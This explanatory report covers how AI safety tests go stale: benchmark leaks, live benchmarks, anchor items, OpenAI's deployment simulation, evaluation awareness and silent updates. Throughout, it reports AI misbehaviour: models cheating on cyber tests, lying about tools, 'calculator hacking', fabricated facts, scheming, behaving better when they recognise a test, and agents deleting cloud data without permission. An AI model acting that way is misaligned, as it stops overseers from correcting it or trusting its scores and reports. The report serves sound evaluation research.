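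In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved detection system had flagged 11 answers that the model, working as a team of agents, had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points and overstated the effect of the leaks.

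*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that search engines' date filters are unreliable, so limiting search to pages from before a test's release may not prevent leaks. Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the forecasting questions tested, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. One reason is that people update old pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) avoids the problem by having agents search a fixed set of documents. This makes scores easier to compare over time, but the test no longer measures how a model handles the current web.

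### Evidence on safety tests

Most of this evidence comes from tests of capabilities such as programming and medical knowledge, where a leak makes a model look more capable than it is. If the test measures a dangerous skill, such as carrying out cyberattacks, a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger could lead to unnecessary restrictions, but it is usually less serious than underestimating it.

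Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* found that models used online solutions to complete hacking challenges in at least 0.3% of CAISI's runs of the Cybench benchmark. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, often by searching for solutions. AISI's staff review the records of each test by hand and know of no successful cheating in their published results.

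Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests have the opposite problem, since contamination makes the model look safer than it is. There is usually no secret answer to copy. The risk is that a model learns to refuse the published prompts but still answers new ones that ask for the same thing. (A model that recognises a published prompt may also realise that someone is testing it.)

The evidence on refusal tests is limited. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that 14 models scored an average of 0.06 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on updated English prompts than on the 2024 originals. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new prompts may also be harder. The search studies did not cover refusal tests.

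The five safety benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed considered leaks a more immediate concern than changes in what counts as harmful. One said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and he sets an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. The other four had not updated their benchmarks and had no plans to.

### Canary strings and private tests

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a test's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if every copy includes the string and developers look for it. Han and colleagues found that people had cut the strings out of copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. A canary string also can't stop a model from learning from discussions of a test, or a developer from training a model to do well on it.

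Restricting downloads has a similar weakness, because anyone with access can upload a copy elsewhere. Both tests already had restrictions on Hugging Face when Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies. OpenAI recommends password-protecting test files, and NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, suggests sharing written solutions only on request.

Keeping the whole test private gives stronger protection, and OpenAI says it will keep investing in privately written tests. But outsiders then can't check the items for mistakes, which can be common even in a carefully prepared test. OpenAI had three experts review each problem in SWE-bench Verified before publishing it. When it later audited 138 of the problems that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many that rejected correct solutions. A private test can also leak when testers run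 it on a developer's servers, since the developer could keep the prompts. One compromise is to publish some items and keep comparable ones private. If newer models improve much more on the public items, contamination is a likely reason.

Even a test that never leaks can go out of date, so some benchmarks add new items on a schedule.

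## Do dated and regularly refreshed benchmarks solve the problem?

A live benchmark is a test that receives new items on a schedule. It can cover harms that nobody had thought of when the first edition came out, and new items reduce the risk of contamination. But someone has to run the model again on each new edition to get an up-to-date score, and that score is hard to compare with the old one because the test has changed.

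### Writing, checking and retiring items

*Position* (2026) describes LiveBench, a test of general abilities that takes its questions from recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. Its developers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, replacing the whole test roughly every six months. Each question has an objectively correct answer, so a program can score the responses.

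Safety tests are harder to refresh, because no competition supplies new harmful requests and deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. The industry consortium MLCommons commissioned prompts for its safety benchmark from three suppliers. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), the first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, says that 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, at most 750 in all. Several AI models jointly score the answers, and MLCommons keeps their details secret so that developers can't get a perfect score by using the same combination as a filter.

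Most of the benchmark's grades depend on when a model is graded. They are based on how its rate of harmful answers compares with that of a reference built from the two safest small open models. A model that fails on 2% of prompts gets a "Good" if the reference also fails on 2%. If better open models later lower the reference's rate to 1%, the same result gets only a "Fair".

Developers also need a rule for retiring items. LiveBench retires them on a schedule, while *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) replaced the 20% or 50% that scored lowest on a quality measure. Developers can also drop items that every model passes, since these no longer distinguish between models. Dropping them makes each edition harder, so scores can fall even if no model has become less safe. Developers would also no longer see whether an old attack has started to work again, so they should keep running the retired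 items separately.

### Turning new laws into new prompts

*AIR-BENCH Live*, from July 2026, automates most of this work. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, sorted risks into 314 narrow categories based on government and company policies. The new version works in four steps:

1. A program searches 16 policy sources, including Congress.gov and the EU AI Office. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts individual clauses, and filters keep those that describe a testable harm. A person reviews the result.
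2. The model matches each clause to an existing category or proposes a new one, again with human review.
3. For each category, the model writes eight prompts in the style of randomly chosen personas. The larger GPT-5.4 suggests improvements, and the smaller model rewrites the prompts. A person can pick the best five, but otherwise the program keeps the first five.
4. The model adds an appeal to authority to some prompts, as a simple jailbreak. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-plus translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

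So far, 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions have led to 21 new categories, including autonomous cyberattacks and theft of model weights. The United States supplied 17 of the clauses and China 6.

This approach is slow to cover harms from new uses of chatbots, because a harm enters the test only after a government has written about it. The older categories also kept their 2024 scoring instructions. If people's standards for one of those categories have changed (h in the formula), new prompts alone won't correct the score.

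The evaluation covered 14 models and 2,680 prompts, two for each of the 335 categories in each of four languages. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The table shows some of the models. The column for other languages is calculated from the published averages, which include English.

| Model | 2024 prompts, English | Live prompts, English | Live prompts, other languages | Live prompts, overall |
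|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because their developers' moderation systems blocked all 2,680 prompts before they reached the models, and the test counted each block as a refusal. The scores therefore measure the filters and don't show how either model would respond to a harmful prompt that got past them. The scores could also go out of date if a developer adjusted its filter without changing the model. Filters that block every test prompt may block many harmless requests too, but the evaluation did not measure this.

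Among the 12 models that answered for themselves, the new English prompts lowered scores by an average of 0.07. Kimi K2 fell by 0.19, from second place to seventh, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20. With 670 English prompts, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance, but drops this large could not. Llama 3 8B fell by 0.09, which contamination can't explain because Meta released the model in April 2024, before the original benchmark came out. This suggests the new prompts are harder.

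On average, the 12 models scored about 0.04 lower in the other languages than in English. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 0.16, while GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher in the other languages. Errors in translation or in scoring the other languages could explain part of these differences.

### Do rankings survive new items?

If a refreshed test ranks models differently from a fixed one, the models may behave differently on new prompts, or one of the tests may be faulty. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *SSP-Bench*. They generated new items on safety, factual accuracy, privacy and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and compared the resulting rankings of 24 models with those from existing fixed tests.

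To reduce dependence on the generating model, the benchmark bases its factual questions on Wikipedia and its harmful requests on a database of real AI incidents. Two people who checked 200 of the safety prompts gave the same label to 93.5% of them.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.65 for over-refusal and 0.57 for factual accuracy, so those rankings partly agreed. For safety, it was −0.016, so a model's rank on the fixed tests was almost no help in predicting its rank on the new one.

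Deniz and colleagues then compared the ranking from the new prompts with each of the nine fixed safety tests separately. Seven of the tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and their average agreed fairly well with the new ranking (tau = 0.67). The other two measure whether a model's output contains harmful language, and their average had no clear relationship with the new ranking. The researchers would have suspected the models if the new ranking had disagreed with all nine tests, but the main fault was in averaging two different things into one safety score.

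This diagnosis depends heavily on one family of models. Alibaba's five Qwen 3.5 models refused about 99% of the new harmful prompts but came last on the fixed average because they did badly on an output test. Leaving them out raises tau from −0.016 to 0.47, judging by the published ranks. Deniz and colleagues also checked HELM Safety, another set of fixed tests, and say it has the same problem. But HELM's overall score agreed with the new ranking slightly better (0.60) than its refusal tests alone did (0.51), so there is only weak evidence that mixing refusal tests with other tests causes the problem elsewhere.

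The old refusal tests still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but the overall score on the fixed tests made the gaps between them look small. That score varied by 14 percentage points across the models, compared with 48 on the new prompts. Llama 3.3 70B had a safety rate of 94% on the fixed tests and 52% on the new prompts.

The new rates don't estimate how often models fail in use, because the researchers chose difficult prompts that brought out differences between the models. The rates also depend on the judge. One judge rated 42% of GPT-4o's answers safe and another 93%, although the two judges ranked the models similarly. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o a rate of 68% under the first judge, without explaining the difference.

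### Comparing scores between editions

Refreshing a test makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. If a developer tests one model on the spring edition and its successor on the autumn edition, a lower score could mean that the new model is less safe or that the new questions are harder. The Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had this problem when it moved to harder questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that scores on the leaderboard's two versions are not comparable.

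One remedy is to include the same anchor items in every edition. In this invented example, each score is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses.

| Model and edition | Anchor items | Items new in that edition |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, spring | 90% | 90% |
| Model B, autumn, if only the items are harder | 90% | 75% |
| Model B, autumn, if only the model is worse | 75% | 75% |
| Model B, autumn, if both are true | 85% | 75% |

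Model B refuses 75% of the new items in all three cases, so the cases would look identical without the anchors. The anchors stay the same, so a lower score on them suggests that the difference comes from the model.

In the last case, the tester can also estimate how much of the fall is due to each cause. A common method is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − β

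Here p is the probability that a model refuses an item, θ is the model's tendency to refuse, and β is how hard the item is to refuse. On the anchors, the left side is 2.20 for model A and 1.73 for model B, so their values of θ differ by about 0.46. On the autumn items, the left side is 1.10 for model B. Adding 0.46 gives 1.56 for model A, or a refusal rate of about 83%. So about 7 points of the 15-point fall come from harder items and 8 from a worse model.

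A small set of anchors may not be precise enough for this. With 100 anchors, the difference between 90% and 85% could be chance, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 700. The formula also assumes that a model's tendency to refuse is the same for every kind of item, which is doubtful if the test mixes several kinds of harm.

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) tested a more flexible version of this method on more than 400 models. With 100 anchor questions from each dataset, the method predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. But it needed results from dozens of reference models, and the study used tests of knowledge and reasoning, adding existing datasets in random order to imitate growth over time. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applied the Rasch model to refusals of harmful requests. It used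 nine reference models to set the scale, and its method adds items when a new model is too safe or too unsafe for the existing items to measure well.

Anchors can also lose validity. If model B was trained on the anchors, it might refuse 90% of them despite being worse than model A, and the tester would wrongly blame the new items. Testers therefore need to keep anchors private, replace a few at a time, and check that the right answers haven't changed.

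Rerunning old models is a more direct remedy. If the tester ran model A on the autumn edition, they would not need to estimate the 83%. Exam boards can rarely retest past candidates, but *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that every AI model can answer every item. Rerunning works only while the old model is available, so models with downloadable weights make the best long-term references. Running each model on both sets of items, as *AIR-BENCH Live* did with its 14 models, also keeps a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in a model.

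Testers should then report scores separately for items from each period, because an average over several years can hide a recent fall. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which follows changes in what people buy. Price statisticians often link an old basket of goods to a new one by pricing both in the same period. Testers can similarly link two editions of a benchmark by running the same model on both.

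The same model can score differently on the same items if the judge changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because the answers are fixed, any shift in their grades must come from the judge. In a test with a newer version of a Google model as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.

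Small differences in score should still be interpreted cautiously after these corrections. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) studied pairs of models from different families whose scores differed by no more than one percentage point. On four of five benchmarks, choosing items that favoured no particular family reversed the order of these pairs more often than choosing comparable items at random.

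### The blind spots of generated items

Automatic generation makes frequent updates practical, but the new items may reflect the weaknesses of the model that wrote them. *AIR-BENCH Live* uses models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family to extract the rules, write and improve the prompts, and score the answers. If these models don't classify some kind of request as harmful, the test may leave it out, and the judge may pass a model that helps with it. Using real laws and incidents broadens the range of subjects, but the wording of the simulated user requests still comes from the generator.

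Deniz and colleagues repeated their safety test with a different panel of models helping to choose the prompts, and the final ranking barely changed (a tau of 0.93). But the panel only helped to filter the prompts and set their difficulty, so the result doesn't rule out blind spots in the model that wrote the prompts.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) tested the effect of changing the generator, the model that rewords the questions. It measured how often models got a reworded question wrong after answering the original correctly. Changing the generator alone moved the average rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Also changing the models that checked the new wording and judged the answers moved it by up to 11.9 points. However, the generator only had to reword existing problems. Two generators could agree closely on that task and still both fail to come up with a new kind of harmful request.

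Using generators and judges from several developers would help if their blind spots differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable anchors and new, undisclosed items with regular checks by people. But human authors leave gaps too. The first version of *AILuminate* contains only single messages, commissioned from contractors rather than collected from real users, so it can't measure how a model responds late in a long conversation.

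## Can recent conversations predict how a model will behave after release?

People who write a safety test have to guess what users will ask, even if they refresh the test often. A developer can instead take test prompts from recent conversations. OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations, using an unreleased model to generate new responses, and counts how often that model misbehaves. It uses the count to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can check the forecast then.

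In the earlier formula, the method replaces the future prompt distribution with a recent one. Its forecast errors therefore give some idea of how quickly conversations go out of date.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
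2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and record how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies by the same instructions and compare the rates.

Here, r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that users had with model Y, and r(X) is the rate at which X misbehaves in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.2 was its predecessor in the study.

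The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning ("Thinking") versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing the result of a search. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

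The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, 2026, and the check on GPT-5.4 ran from March 12 to 26, so the forecast had to hold for conversations 6 to 15 weeks later. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on April 20, before they looked at the real results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

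### Predicting which problems will grow

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of challenging prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Both methods produced results for nine categories of disallowed content. Over the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was correct in 4 of 4 cases and the challenging prompts in 2 of 4.

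Of the six misses by the challenging prompts, three concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't show any change. In real use, the extremism rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's only miss was on sexual content from GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third but the rate rose by two thirds.

The simulation had no such advantage when rates changed less. In the other 14 cases, it was right 8 times and the challenging prompts were right 9 times. A developer can't use the 92% to decide how far to trust a particular forecast, because they can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Selecting cases by the size of the forecast change gives a more useful figure. Judging by the published rates, the simulation got the direction right in 10 of the 12 cases where it predicted a change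 by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Predicting how often they will happen

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error in a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The median error over all three releases was also a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates.

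Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 predicts its behaviour about as well as the simulation does. The published rates imply a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, with a median error of about 1.5 times for both. Both correlations are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and most stay that way from one model to the next.

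The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
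| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it missed a large rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

The researchers had planned a formal comparison with the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by its average negative log-likelihood:

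L(p) = −[ K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies graded, and K is the number of those that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is p = K/N. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test provided no evidence that it was more accurate (p-value = 0.66).

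This score gives more weight to common misbehaviour. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it worsened the score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Someone worried about rare but serious failures might prefer a different score.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in each of those 11 categories.

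The simulation forecast better than the challenging prompts did, with a lower (better) score in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the real results, so they say this result should not count as confirmation. The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline, because the researchers turned failure rates on those prompts into forecasts by fitting a line with two parameters to data from only three earlier models.

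The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, has even less evidence to support it. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. But the researchers already knew about it when they tested the search, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

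### How quickly the conversations go out of date

A forecast can be wrong because conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recent conversations:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

The left side is the ratio of the forecast to the real rate. The first bracket compares two rates for the same model in the same test environment, where only the conversations differ. The second compares two rates on conversations from the same period, where only the environment differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations is 30, and the real rate is 60. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 3, which is a factor of 1.5 from the conversations multiplied by a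 factor of 2 from the environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, conversations 6 to 15 weeks old distorted the rates less than an unrealistic test did.

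A 2.5-fold error could still matter for a safety decision. Some of the error may come from GPT-5.2's replies in the old conversations rather than from users, because those replies may have influenced what GPT-5.4 wrote next.

The study also tracked the rates from week to week while each model was in use, which is close to measuring R_t for a frozen model. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, but the opposite was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so the variation doesn't come only from users. Chance probably contributed too, since the GPT-5.2 sample has about 27,000 conversations a week and a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would turn up only once or twice a week.

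Williams and colleagues took conversations from a long period to even out seasonal effects. They now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better, though they did not test this directly.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

The researchers tested a much longer gap with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that the LENS study also used. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

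Age is only one possible reason for the larger error. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that people chose to share these conversations, so sensitive subjects may be missing. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Even so, testing a model on old conversations can reveal a new fault. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in tests on WildChat conversations and in real use, although those conversations predate the model. This fault lay mainly in the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

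WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Larger errors in these categories are plausible because WildChat contains little work with tools, but how much larger is unclear.

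Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for deception. Without that reasoning, the average WildChat error for these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Models that recognise tests

Real conversations also have the advantage that they don't look like tests. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would with a real user, and its score would then overstate its safety.

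Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Model said it was being tested | Model reasoned about grading or monitoring |
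|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task. In every group of traditional tests, the copy of GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of runs as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

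These percentages show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, not that it always notices one or changes its behaviour. They also don't apply to all older tests. OpenAI builds many of its tests from real conversations, including the challenging prompts, which this comparison did not include.

A test that a developer reuses for years can lose validity with each new model, because newer models may be better at recognising it, though a frozen model won't improve at this. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) already described results complicated by models' growing ability to recognise tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests.

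In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Apollo had only a few days for testing. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar judgement by Apollo on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

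Newer models may also show more evaluation awareness in simulated conversations. In a simulation of internal coding work at OpenAI, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from several models, so the figures aren't fully comparable. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour remained lower than Sol's by about the same margin.

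### Simulating coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. The agent may need files that have since changed, and an untested model could delete data or leak secrets if it had access to live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the agent's tool responses. They gave this second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

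They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

How realistic a simulation seems depends on the judge. In the later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated version about 42% of the time. The drop might be due to a more capable judge, but the models and tasks had also changed.

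The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports increases of similar size in monitoring of real internal use, which gives the method some support. The simulation predicted a decrease for Astra. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol in 54,218 tasks.

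### Forecasts that nobody could check

The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts for ChatGPT and said that they reflected "a particular point in time". But by July, OpenAI had changed its simulation and measurement methods so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future.

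Comparing published forecasts across system cards can be misleading. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same new simulation, it found no significant change in harassment, even though the published forecast was 85% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (8.6 per 100,000 replies, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5). The only significant changes it reported in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in poor mental health responses.

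The fifth step is possible only if the developer keeps the old graders and software until it has checked the forecast, or reruns the old forecast with the new ones.

### What recent conversations leave out

Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in a sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but they also recommend separate tests for rare and severe harms.

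Like any test written before release, old conversations also can't include uses, news or attacks that come later. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if models' abilities changed suddenly. All four models in the study belonged to one series in the same product, and successive releases were at most a few months apart.

The simulation covers only the next reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model over a long conversation. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That finding may hold for the average rate but not for emotional conversations, where safeguards can weaken over many messages.

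Checking a forecast after release also doesn't reveal mistakes by the grader. If GPT-5, as the grader, overlooks a subtle kind of deception in both the simulated and the real replies, the predicted and observed rates will agree, but both will be too low. The graders depend partly on the model's written reasoning, so they may miss more if future models reveal less in it.

Finally, OpenAI staff designed the method, graded the replies with an OpenAI model and checked the forecasts on private data. Publishing the failed comparison and the corrections makes the study more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the study. WildChat allows a partial check. Sheahan and Carroll used it to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, for the 11 models that both covered. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge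 might favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a shared bias remains possible.

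## How often do developers test a released model again?

In its forecasting study, OpenAI measured how its models behaved in real use after release. Developers rarely publish checks like that. Public records show that they test each new model before release and often compare it with the previous one, but contain very little evidence that they rerun safety tests on an unchanged model because the world around it has changed.

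When a developer says it re-evaluates its models, it may mean that it tests each new version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.4. It may also mean that it tests a deployed system after updating part of it, such as a filter or the system prompt, or that it reruns tests on a model that hasn't changed to find out whether the old results still hold.

Developers learn little about an old version by testing a new one, and the old version may stay in use for months. Earlier results also can't replace a test after an update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, shows with a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably establish whether it will stay safe after its developer updates it.

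### What nine developers disclose

A silent update is an undisclosed change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on how well outsiders can follow such changes. Their 29-question Silent Updates Scorecard draws on more than 270 pieces of evidence from system cards, release notes, terms of service and technical documentation. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

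| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents new safety tests at major releases | 6 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 |

Six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Cohere) document new tests at major releases, which is evidence that they test new versions. None of the Scorecard's 29 questions covers whether a developer reruns tests on an unchanged model, so the Scorecard can't show how many do.

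Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as a partial success. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, it gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, though it may not describe the model users receive.

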